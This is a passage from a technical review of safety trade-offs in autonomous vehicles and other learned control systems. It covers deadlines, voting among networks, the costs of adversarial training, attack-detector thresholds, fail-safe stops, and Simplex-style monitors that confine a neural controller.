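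An anytime algorithm solves this problem by stopping at a deadline. It keeps a usable answer ready and improves it for as long as time allows. Its response time is bounded if the time to its first answer is bounded and the processor can stop the work promptly. Graphics processors do not usually interrupt work in progress, so engineers would have to divide the network into short stages. The bound applies only to when an answer arrives, and an answer taken early may be wrong. In *Tradeoffs in Reactive Systems Design* (Castrillón-Mazo, Jerad and colleagues), a working group at a 2025 seminar suggests attaching a time and a confidence score to each answer, so that later components can adjust how much they rely on it.

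The planner in *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) checks its planned movements for collisions and revises those that look dangerous, so its average planning time can hide how much longer it takes in some scenes. Planning took 0.357 seconds per trajectory without revisions, 0.434 with the recommended settings, and 1.162 when the planner treated every movement as dangerous, all on the same data-centre graphics processor. The planner is therefore slowest in the scenes where a quick reaction is most likely to matter. Perception time can also depend on the scene. *ADPerf* (2025) measured an average of 116 milliseconds for 3D obstacle detection, and the time rose with the number of objects.

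Engineers can have the system process the most critical part of an image first. If the road directly ahead fills a quarter of the image and the work grows with the area, a network that needs 40 milliseconds for the whole image could process that part in about 10. The worst-case time for that region also falls, as long as nothing else delays the first step. But the car will detect a child running into the road from the side later than if it had processed the whole image at once, because the child starts outside that region.

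Weng and Yun applied the same idea to places along a route. Their car normally used images at three-quarters of full resolution but switched to full resolution near traffic lights, which look small in the image. In one set of simulated drives, it had 15 red-light violations, compared with 42 when it always used the lower resolution. The car got the lights' locations from the simulator, though a map could also provide them. Weng and Yun set the delays themselves, so the result is an improvement in average driving, not a timing bound.

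This scheme also lets the deadline depend on the scene, because the car waits longer where a detailed answer matters more than a fast one. As the earlier braking example showed, driving a little faster can leave far less time to start braking, so one fixed deadline would be too strict at low speed or too loose at high speed. But a car cannot calculate the deadline for an obstacle it has not yet detected, so a cautious designer would have to assume there is one just beyond the area the car has confirmed is clear. The seminar's working group left open how to define such deadlines.

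### A vote among several networks

If three networks are each wrong on 1% of images and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on about 0.03%. Martín and colleagues explain that ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on artificial intelligence and functional safety, proposes voting among diverse networks for this reason. The networks need to be diverse because if all three miss a person carrying a sheet of cardboard, the vote will also be wrong.

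Voting multiplies the computation for each image. On the Jetson Orin Nano, Martín and colleagues found that two medium-sized networks could each process 58 images a second without any run finishing late, and a small one could process 127. Running all three in turn would take about 17 + 17 + 8 = 42 milliseconds per image, so the system could vote on only about 24 images a second.

Running the networks at the same time does not necessarily avoid this delay. In the two-network tests on the A100 described earlier, ordinary sharing without partitions produced the most late results for medium-sized and large networks. Software that combines the work of several programs made late results much less frequent, especially for large networks. These measurements do not establish an upper limit for the worst case.

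The voting rule also affects timing. Suppose each network independently misses its deadline in 1% of cycles. A system that waits for all three will be late in about 3% of cycles. One that acts as soon as any two have finished will be late in about 0.03%, but it must decide what to do if those two disagree. On a shared processor, the networks are likely to be late together, so the second rule would reduce lateness by less than this.

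### Waiting to be sure

A system with a single network can also check a detection against the images that follow. Suppose a detector reports a non-existent obstacle in one image out of 100. At ten images a second, a car that brakes for every report would brake unnecessarily about every ten seconds. If it waits for three reports in a row and the errors are independent, it would brake unnecessarily about once every 28 hours. Waiting delays braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres. But errors in successive images are often linked, as noted earlier, so waiting would prevent fewer false alarms than this for the same delay.

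In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

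The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then held back braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, and the human operator could take over. The software was designed to brake hard only if that would avoid a collision altogether, so with 0.2 seconds left it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, or about 17 metres per second.

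The Board's figures allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 19 metres per second when the suppression began. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, the most its software allowed, it would still have hit her, but at about 8 metres per second. This assumes that the brakes would have responded instantly, so the real reduction in speed would have been smaller. The delay was one of several failures. The software had already spent more than four seconds without recognising the danger, and the Board gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. Uber later removed the action suppression.

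Uber had good reason to avoid unnecessary hard braking, because a car that brakes hard may be hit from behind. But the software could have braked partially while it checked whether the obstacle was real. Braking at 3 metres per second squared during a one-second check would slow a car by 3 metres per second. If the obstacle turned out not to exist, the passengers would have felt a moderate slowdown.

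### Waiting for a person

Asking a remote operator for confirmation adds the delay of the radio link and the operator's reaction time. *LAVQA* (2025) simulated the link delay for a human who helps supervise an automated car. When the car was merging, a delay of 100 milliseconds made a rising collision risk visible 0.12 seconds late, and a delay of 400 milliseconds made it visible 0.48 seconds late. In another scenario, with delays of 300 milliseconds or more, the estimated risk did not reach the danger level before the collision. The link delay alone therefore makes a remote operator a poor last defence against a sudden hazard.

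Slow replies from remote staff can cause problems even when a car is stationary. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of action, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo says its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog delayed the replies, which added to the congestion.

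Waymo said it had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and was adapting them to its larger fleet. It also planned to give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. The California Public Utilities Commission, one of Waymo's regulators, said it was looking into the stoppages.

Short average waits on normal days would not have revealed this weakness. Suppose ten operators each need 20 seconds per question, so together they can answer 30 a minute. At 20 questions a minute, most cars get a quick reply. At 40, the queue grows by ten every minute, and after half an hour a new question waits ten minutes. A power cut affects many cars at once, so designers cannot treat the cars' questions as independent when deciding how many staff they need. They also have to decide what a car should do if no reply comes. It could pull over where there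 is room, or cross carefully as it would at a four-way stop.

### Slow reasoning above a fast control loop

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and text and produces movements. Such models may handle unusual situations better than smaller networks, but they are slow. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* also reports test drives with DriveVA, one of the models that met the paper's 1.2-second deadline on computing time but missed it end to end. The car took an image every half second, and the model could start only on an image taken after it had finished the previous plan. When a run took slightly over a second, the next one had to wait for the image at 1.5 seconds, so nearly all plans were 1.5 seconds apart. Cutting the computing time from 1.4 seconds to 1.1 would not have made the plans more frequent, but cutting it to just under a second would have.

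General-purpose models take even longer. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four such models drove a Toyota Corolla round a 127-metre course marked with cones, at no more than 3.5 metres per second and with a safety driver on board. Their median times per motion command ranged from 4.9 to 22.2 seconds. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the car typically moved about 4 metres between taking an image and receiving the command based on it. Only Astra finished the course, on its second attempt. Besides responding slowly, the models misjudged which side of a row of cones to drive on.

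Designers often deal with this by running a slow model and a fast controller side by side. In *SWIFT*, the slow model takes 942 milliseconds to fully update its representation of the scene. The fast controller combines the latest observations with the stored result of that update and produces a new command in 110 milliseconds. The delay test described above suggests that this faster response could help a great deal. But a car at 20 metres per second travels 19 metres in 942 milliseconds, so the fast controller has to detect and respond to any new obstacle by itself.

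A faster loop explains at most part of the gains from this kind of design. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) puts a model that reasons five times a second above a small network that acts 20 times a second. In simulation, the car left its route 4.3 times per kilometre, compared with 25 for a system that acted ten times a second without the small network. When the small network also acted only ten times a second, the driving score was still 34.0, and the paper attributes the improvement in score to the network rather than to fresher commands. However, collisions with other vehicles became more frequent per kilometre, partly because the car got far enough to meet more traffic.

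The fast loop also needs a rule for when the slow model's instructions become too old to follow. In *DrivingBench*, every command has a time limit of between 5 and 60 seconds, and the car brakes if no new command arrives in that time. Ramabadran and colleagues also told the models how old each image was. An earlier version of their software had hidden the delay by having the models submit paths for the car to follow. In one test, the car moved 2.4 metres while the model was planning, and the software rejected a valid turn because the car was no longer at the start of the path. Braking when a command expires is reasonable in an empty car park, but stopping on a motorway could be dangerous. A 5-second limit would also let a car there travel more than 100 metres on an old instruction.

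## Where resistance to attack conflicts with safe behaviour

A defence can make a car less safe even when it adds no delay. A network trained to resist attacks may recognise fewer pedestrians when there is no attack, and a false alarm from an attack detector may stop the car in fast traffic.

### Training against the worst allowed change

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to reduce its average loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the goal as

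min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ],

where *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *L* the loss, δ the attacker's change and ε the largest change allowed. E stands for the average over the data.

Training alternates between the two halves of this formula. With the parameters fixed, it first searches for a harmful change to the image, usually by nudging every pixel value several times in the direction that raises the loss. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a ten-step search makes each round of training take nine times as much computation. But the finished network runs no slower, an advantage over randomised smoothing.

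Accuracy on ordinary images can fall because the network has to give up information that is useful but easy to tamper with. Tsipras and colleagues construct a case where this is unavoidable. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the correct label 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features, each random with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the correct label. One weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 indicates the correct label 99.9% of the time.

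An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 reverses the weak ones, so their average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same shift can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

No classifier can combine the two strengths. If *p* is the reliability of the strong feature, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of at most *e* has an accuracy under attack of at most

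*e* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

When *p* is 0.95, a classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs is right on at most 19% of attacked ones. The strong feature contradicts the weak ones in 5% of ordinary inputs. To reach 99% accuracy, the classifier can get at most a fifth of these wrong, so it must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of them. The attacker reverses the weak features, which makes the other 95% of inputs look just like these. The classifier still follows the weak features, so it is right on at most a fifth of them. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the data distribution.

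### Whether real images force the same choice

Real images may not resemble this construction. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how far apart differently labelled images are in four datasets. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, any two images with different labels differed by at least 0.21 in some colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks are usually limited to changing each colour value by at most 0.031 (8 levels out of 255).

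If images from different classes are always at least 2*r* apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It gives each image the label of the nearest class. After a change smaller than *r*, an image is still less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from every other, so its label stays the same. The proof assumes access to every image each class could contain, which no training set provides. Yang and colleagues therefore blame current training methods, which produce networks that do much better on training images than on new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the importance of training set size.

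Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* that if a classifier can take any shape, the robust boundary between two classes lies close to the best ordinary boundary. The distance is at most proportional to ε if the ordinary boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners. This limits how far the boundary moves, but it doesn't limit how many images end up on the wrong side. The proof for finite data also requires an enormous number of examples. For CIFAR-10 images and the usual attack limit, that number has thousands of digits.

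From a small experiment with people, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original labels, so people match those labels only about 90% of the time. To score 100%, a classifier would have to label some images "horse" when people see something else. Near the top of the scale, a higher score would therefore no longer mean a safer network.

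### Current figures

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust networks with conventionally trained networks of the same or a similar design. The last column of the table gives the average difference in ordinary accuracy between the two.

| Images and attack limit | Average accuracy on ordinary images | Average accuracy under attack | Difference from conventional training |
|---|---|---|---|
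| CIFAR-10, 8 levels per colour value | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), 8 levels | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

For most of the CIFAR networks, Bunzel found no conventional result for the same design and used one for a related design. The averages include old networks and none newer than 2024. At the 8-level limit, the most robust CIFAR-10 network correctly classifies 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.3% of images under attack. The best conventional network correctly classifies 99.5% of ordinary images.

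Accuracy under attack has improved steadily, but the gains have required a lot of computation. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, report a rise from 44% to 71% in six years. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy by scale alone would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

Some new methods improve accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images, so not every existing network faces a true trade-off between the two. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports higher accuracy on both than the methods it builds on, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists other such methods, including training on extra unlabelled images. Combining a robust classifier with a conventional one also helps. Of the robust CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel compares at the 8-level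 limit, a hybrid of this kind has the highest accuracy on ordinary images, at 95.2%.

Even within a single method, a small gain in resistance to attack can come with a much larger loss of ordinary accuracy. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports a test in which training one network against a stronger attack raised its accuracy under attack from 50.7% to 50.9% but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6%. This loss of accuracy is well measured for the networks people have built, but it has been proven unavoidable only for constructed data.

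### What happens in a control loop

If the best conventional CIFAR-10 network gets every attacked image wrong, the most robust network makes fewer mistakes overall only when an attacker alters more than about 7% of all images. Few cars will ever face attacks that frequent, but counting mistakes is a poor way to choose between the networks because an attacker would choose the moment when a mistake does most harm.

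These benchmarks also cover only faint changes to an image, not printed patches. Their accuracy figures do not show whether errors are scattered or all concern one person, as with the missed pedestrian described earlier.

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested how adversarial training affects driving. They trained networks to follow a road from camera images taken in summer and winter, then let each one steer in a simulator built from real recordings. Most conventionally trained networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. No network trained against the larger attacks could drive safely, although bigger networks performed better. In autumn scenes, which were missing from the training data, adversarial training made driving significantly worse. These runs measured how much adversarial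 training reduces safety in normal driving, but not how many crashes it would prevent during an attack.

In a second test, networks recognised hand gestures that switch a mobile robot on and off. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), by the same group, described earlier trials on the physical robot, which suggested that it needed gesture recognition with an accuracy above 90%.

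| Network and training | Accuracy on new, ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Medium network, conventional | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| Medium network, adversarial | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| Largest network, conventional | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Largest network, adversarial with an added technique | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Accuracy can appear higher under attack because the two accuracy columns come from different sets of images. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss in accuracy is an order of magnitude larger than the gain in robustness. The largest network is an exception, because adversarial training improved both of its scores. It still scored just under 90%, while a smaller conventional network reached 94.1%. Larger networks may therefore ease this conflict, but they also take longer to run.

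### How sensitive an attack alarm should be

Engineers can leave the network unchanged and add a detector that stops the car when it flags a possible attack. As with the distance detector described earlier, a lower alarm threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. Here, each false alarm stops the car unnecessarily.

Since attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. If a share π of drives are under attack, and the detector raises an alarm in a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the others, the probability that an alarm is real is

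π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

Suppose a fleet makes 10 million drives and an attacker targets 100 of them. A sensitive detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one ordinary drive in 1,000. It produces 99 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so about 1% of its alarms are real. With a higher threshold, the detector catches only 80% of attacks but raises a false alarm on one ordinary drive in 100,000, so 44% of its alarms are real.

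Suppose also that one in 10 undetected attacks causes a crash, and that a sudden stop prevents that crash, but one in 1,000 sudden stops causes a different crash.

| Detector | Attacks missed | Sudden stops | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Sensitive | 1 | About 10,100 | 10.2 |
| Less sensitive | 20 | About 180 | 2.2 |

The sensitive detector catches nearly every attack, but the fleet would be slightly safer without it. Stopping for an alarm is worthwhile only if the probability that the alarm is real exceeds the risk of stopping divided by the risk of ignoring an attack. Here that threshold is 0.001/0.1, or 1%, and slightly fewer than 1% of the sensitive detector's alarms are real.

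The best threshold also depends on how common attacks are. If someone publishes an attack method and attackers target one drive in 1,000, the sensitive detector leads to about 30 crashes and the less sensitive one to about 208. Engineers would then want to lower the threshold quickly, but they may not learn that attacks have become more common until after several have happened.

A gentler response reduces the conflict. If the car slows down instead of stopping suddenly, and slowing down causes a crash only once in 100,000 times, the sensitive detector leads to 0.2 crashes in the original example, compared with 2 for the other detector. This assumes that slowing down is enough to prevent the harm. The car could also slow down at the first alarm and stop only if a second, independent check confirms the alarm.

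The fleet's numbers are invented, but the conflict follows from probability theory whenever a detector can't fully separate normal drives from attacks. A better detector separates them more reliably. The industrial detector described earlier, which wrongly flagged at least 3% of normal samples, would be useless for triggering stops on a road.

### When an attacker wants the car to stop

A fail-safe stop protects a driverless car's passengers when a sensor breaks or a computer crashes. It also gives an attacker an easy way to disable the car, because causing an apparent fault is usually simpler than taking control. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The taxis were behaving as designed. Making a car stop for more kinds of fault gives attackers more ways to stop it.

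Stopping one taxi is a nuisance, but an attacker who could stop a whole fleet at once might block the roads that ambulances use. Stopping can also endanger passengers, for example on a railway crossing, and a drone cannot safely stop its motors in the air.

Moving out of the way can be more dangerous than staying still. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her and came to a halt. Its software misjudged the type of collision, and the taxi pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 6 metres. Nobody had attacked the taxi. Pulling over makes sense after most collisions, but here it caused serious harm because the system had not recognised that someone was under the car.

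In degraded operation, the car keeps driving with fewer functions, perhaps at walking pace and using only the sensors not thought to be compromised. An attacker who triggers this mode gains less than one who triggers a stop, and the car can still leave a railway crossing. But the remaining sensors and software have to work, and if the car has misidentified the compromised part, it may continue under the attacker's influence. Choosing between stopping and degraded operation is mostly a matter of engineering judgement. The San Francisco cases show that both dangers are real, but they don't show how often either response prevents harm.

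### Recovering within a time limit

The car can also try to remove the attacker. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2023) compares designs that do this, based on how long the plant can remain safe at each stage. It divides time into control cycles and assumes that an attacker who has broken in can send any command to the actuators until the system recovers.

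The BFT++ design runs several versions of the controller, each with internally different software. An intrusion that works on one version makes another crash, and the crash triggers recovery from a backup. In the worst case Al Maruf and colleagues report, the attacker has control for two cycles and recovery takes two more, so the plant has to withstand four cycles of wrong commands. Another design, YOLO ("You Only Live Once"), reloads clean software at regular intervals, so it doesn't need to detect the intrusion. However, it sends no control input while restarting.

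A car following another at the same speed shows what these times mean. Suppose the attacker accelerates it at *a* for a time *t*₁, the controller then restarts for *t*₂ while the car coasts, and finally the car brakes at *b* until it is no longer closing in. If the car in front keeps a constant speed, the gap shrinks by

*at*₁²/2 + *at*₁*t*₂ + (*at*₁)²/(2*b*).

Let *a* be 3 metres per second squared and *b* be 8.

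| Design | Time under attack | Restart | Gap lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFT++ with cycles of 0.1 seconds, treating all four as hostile | 0.4 s | None | 0.3 m |
| Restart after every 5 seconds of operation | Up to 5 s | 1 s | 67 m |
| Restart after every second of operation | Up to 1 s | 1 s | 5 m |

More frequent restarts give the attacker less time but leave the car without control more often. In the last row, the car has no controller for half of every journey, even if nobody attacks. If a pedestrian steps out just as a restart begins, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 20 metres before it can respond.

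This is a true trade-off for a single controller with a fixed restart time. A second controller eases it, because one can control the system while the other restarts. Some designs instead hand control to a simple safety controller after each restart and disconnect the outside interfaces while it runs.

Al Maruf and colleagues derive conditions under which the plant stays safe and apply them to a model of adaptive cruise control. Their results assume that the attacker cannot jam or deceive the sensors. Restarting would not help against a printed patch anyway, because the clean copy of the network has the same weakness. The 0.3-metre figure also covers only speed, and an attacker who controlled the steering could do more damage in the same time.

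### Letting the right people in

Someone who needs urgent access to a machine may not have its password. Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani describe a related problem in Jarvis, a system that learns to run a smart home. Jarvis makes only those changes that occurred often enough during a supervised learning period, and blocks the rest as potentially unsafe. This should stop it from unlocking the front door for a burglar, but it might also stop it from unlocking the door for the fire brigade unless someone rehearsed a fire during the learning period.

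The conflict is harder to resolve for implanted defibrillators. A patient may arrive unconscious at a hospital abroad, where staff need to read or change the implant's settings at once. They can't do so if the device requires a key that only the patient's own clinic holds, but if it accepts commands from anyone, an attacker can change the settings too. In 2008, Daniel Halperin, Kevin Fu and colleagues used radio equipment in a laboratory, at a range of a few centimetres, to read patient data from a commercial defibrillator, change its therapy settings and make it deliver a shock.

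Designers can ease the conflict by requiring physical closeness instead of a password. The implant might accept a new programming device only if someone holds it against the patient's chest, which is easy for hospital staff but impossible for a distant attacker. The implant can also vibrate or sound an alert whenever someone connects, so that a conscious patient notices an intruder. Neither measure stops an attacker who can get close to a sleeping patient. Laboratory tests have shown that such attacks are possible, but nobody has good figures for how often attacks or locked-out doctors would cause harm, so designers have to balance the two risks by judgement.

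### Repairing a system that has already passed its tests

A security patch is most useful on the day someone discovers the weakness, before anyone has had time to test how the patch affects safety. Attackers can also get in through the update channel, as in Zhao's example of the bypassed signature check.

In August 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a software update for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers, because someone nearby with suitable equipment could have changed their settings. The update took about three minutes at a clinic, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode. Based on earlier updates, Abbott expected 0.023% of devices to lose their settings and 0.003% to stop working completely, or about 107 and 14 devices if every patient had the update.

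The FDA knew of no patient harmed through the weakness, so whether the update made patients safer overall depended on how many attacks it would prevent. The failure rates were based on experience, but nobody could estimate the number of prevented attacks well, so the decision still needed judgement. The FDA advised patients and doctors to discuss the risks, and suggested that patients who depend on their pacemaker have the update where temporary pacing was available.

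Retraining a self-driving car's network to resist a new attack restarts the count of failure-free trials used to check it. Supporting a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000 takes 3,000 such trials, or a month at 100 a day. Until then, the cars remain vulnerable unless their operator restricts where they drive.

Keeping security software separate from the network lets engineers replace a faulty signature check without retraining anything, though they still have to confirm that the new check meets its deadlines. Manufacturers can also agree on the tests with a regulator beforehand. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the maker of a medical device that uses AI can submit a plan describing future changes to the model and how it will validate them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application. This saves time on approval but not on testing, and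 an unexpected attack may require a change that the plan does not cover.

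## Architectures that confine the learned component

Engineers can also accept that a network will sometimes be wrong, late or under an attacker's control, and limit the harm it can do. The network still controls the plant, but a small amount of trusted software takes over when the plant gets close to danger. This software does not need to diagnose the cause. It must take over early enough to prevent harm, but each unnecessary takeover reduces the performance gained from using the network.

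### The Simplex architecture on a pendulum

The Simplex architecture has three parts: an untrusted controller that performs well, a simpler trusted controller, and a runtime monitor that decides which of the two drives the plant. Its inventors wanted a safe way to try new controllers on safety-critical machines. Nesti and colleagues used it to confine a neural network that keeps a pendulum upright at the end of a horizontal arm by turning the arm with a motor. They acknowledge that this task doesn't need a neural network, but the pendulum falls quickly, which makes the task a demanding test of timing.

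The network has 128 neurons in one hidden layer and learned the task in simulation. Every 4 milliseconds, it receives the angles of the arm and the pole and how fast each is changing, and it sets the motor's voltage. The trusted controller takes the same four numbers, multiplies the error in each by a fixed gain and adds up the results. This rule is simple enough for engineers to work out its region of attraction, which is the set of states it can bring back to balance. If the pole leans too far or falls too fast, the state is outside this region and the trusted controller can't rebalance the pole.

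The exact region has no formula, so Nesti and colleagues approximated it with an ellipsoid designed to fit inside it. If *x* is the list of four numbers, measured from the balanced position, the ellipsoid contains every state for which

*x*ᵀ*Px* < 1.

*P* is a table of weights, which an optimisation program chose to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. The left-hand side is 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced and 1 at the ellipsoid's edge, so it is an index of danger. The network controls the pole until the index reaches 1, when the monitor switches to the trusted controller. The monitor switches back only when the index has fallen below 0.1.

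With a single threshold, control could switch back and forth many times a second. The lower threshold prevents this, but it is strict. The region with an index below 0.1 is about a third as wide as the ellipsoid in each direction, so in four dimensions it has 1% of the ellipsoid's volume.

In a test on the real pendulum, the network began to lose control of the pole after a hard push. The monitor switched to the trusted controller, which restored the balance, and the network then resumed control. To check the ellipsoid, Nesti and colleagues also simulated states on its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The trusted controller recovered from every sampled state, though they note that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

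The ellipsoid depends only on the plant and the trusted controller. Engineers can therefore retrain the network without repeating this analysis.

### The prediction that the monitor leaves out

A monitor that looks only at the current state can hand over too late. Suppose a pole's lean *x* grows by 10% each cycle, and the motor can change it by up to 0.1 in either direction:

*x*(*n* + 1) = 1.1 *x*(*n*) + *u*(*n*), with *u* between −0.1 and 0.1.

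The trusted controller can recover the pole from any lean below 1. At 1, the motor's strongest push only stops the lean from growing. If the monitor hands over to the trusted controller at 0.95, the network is still in control at 0.94. One push in the wrong direction then takes the lean to 1.134, which is too far for the trusted controller to recover.

To rule this out, the monitor has to calculate where the network's command would take the plant and reject the command if the result is outside the region. Nesti and colleagues say a full guarantee of stability needs this one-step-ahead prediction, but they left it out, citing the system's tight limits on time and resources, the small size of the ellipsoid compared with the true region, and the absence of the problem in their experiments.

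The monitor doesn't need the prediction if the ellipsoid is small enough to leave a sufficient margin between the handover point and the edge of the true region. If the monitor in the example hands over at 0.8 instead of 0.95, the worst possible command takes the lean only to 0.98, which is still recoverable. But Nesti and colleagues did not show that the pendulum's margin is large enough for the worst command its network could send. They therefore gave up the proof that the trusted controller will always receive a recoverable pole, partly to save time. They don't report how long a prediction would take, so a more efficient program might remove the conflict between keeping this proof and saving time.

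### Isolating the two controllers with a hypervisor

The trusted controller offers little protection if an attacker who breaks into the neural network's software can also change the controller. Nesti and colleagues run both controllers on one chip under a hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating systems and gives each its own processor cores, memory and devices. For the pendulum, Linux runs the neural network on three cores, and a small real-time operating system runs the monitor and the trusted controller on the fourth.

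Only the trusted side can reach the sensors and the motor. It sends each measurement to Linux through one channel and reads the network's command from another. An attacker who takes over Linux can send any command, but the monitor treats it like any other from the untrusted side.

The hypervisor also divides the cache and reserves memory bandwidth for each side, which should reduce the cache interference that Völp and colleagues warn about. The hypervisor can also detect from outside when an operating system behaves unusually, shut it down and restore a clean copy, though the experiments did not test this.

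Two separate computers would share even less, but would add weight and use more power. On a single chip, both controllers depend on the same power supply and on a hypervisor without exploitable flaws. de Niz (2022), in *Assurance and Security for AI CPS*, a set of slides, describes a design that uses a hypervisor with formally verified memory protection and also protects the backup's timing. If the system must act within a time *D*, and the trusted backup needs at most *R*ₜ to respond, the untrusted program has to finish within

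*D* − *R*ₜ.

If the deadline is 100 milliseconds and the backup controller needs 5 milliseconds to run, the backup takes over when the network has sent no command after 95 milliseconds. Designers then have to prove a bound on the backup's running time but not on the network's.

### How much time the network had left

The pendulum's control task runs every 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 samples, its end-to-end latency, including the trip to Linux, the network's computation and the trip back, ranged from 289 to 3,976 microseconds, so the slowest sample finished only 24 microseconds before the period ended.

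This observed maximum is not a worst-case bound. Ten thousand samples correspond to 40 seconds of operation. If they were independent, they would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about three runs in 10,000 are late, which allows one late run about every 13 seconds.

The architecture makes a late run much less dangerous. The monitor checks every 2 milliseconds whether Linux has delivered a fresh command, and can switch to the trusted controller if it hasn't. A slow network reduces performance somewhat but shouldn't let the pole fall. If the network were often late, however, the trusted controller would be in control most of the time and there would be little point in having the network.

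The trusted side was much faster. Computing the danger index took at most 0.4 microseconds, and each of the other steps that Nesti and colleagues timed separately, such as reading the sensors, took at most 4 microseconds. These figures are also observed maxima, and safety depends on them more directly because nothing takes over if the monitor is late.

### The rover tests

No simple equation describes every obstacle a rover might meet, so Nesti and colleagues gave the rover's monitor distance limits instead of an ellipsoid. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object ahead and on each side. The trusted software limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outermost of three zones and to 1 metre per second in the middle zone. In the innermost zone, it stops the rover until a human operator allows it to continue. The camera is connected only to the untrusted side, because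 distances estimated from images are less reliable.

The tests took place in laboratory corridors, including a course about 20 metres long.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Drive at a wall or obstacle at almost 3 metres per second, the rover's top speed | The limits slowed the rover and it stopped without a collision |
| Normal run with the network | The rover finished without a safety stop |
| Cardboard box thrown in front of the rover | The monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle |
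| Simulated attack that doubles the network's output | The monitor limited the speed and the rover finished without a safety stop |

Nesti and colleagues say their attack "might not be a proper cyber-attack". They sent a multiplier to an input they had built into the network's software for the attack. They did not try to break out of Linux, overload the shared memory or spoof the laser scanner, so the test shows that the speed limits work but gives little evidence of how well the hypervisor isolates the two sides.

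The attack also breaks an assumption behind the design's small side zones. Larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor two metres wide, and Nesti and colleagues considered small ones sufficient because the network's output could not exceed 1 metre per second. Part of the safety argument therefore depends on the untrusted network, whose output the attack doubles. The rover still finished the course, but the top-speed test covered only obstacles in front.

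The rover's trusted side was also larger than the pendulum's. Its drivers and robotics software needed Linux, so it ran a reduced version without internet access. This took two processor cores instead of one and left more code in which an attacker might find a flaw.

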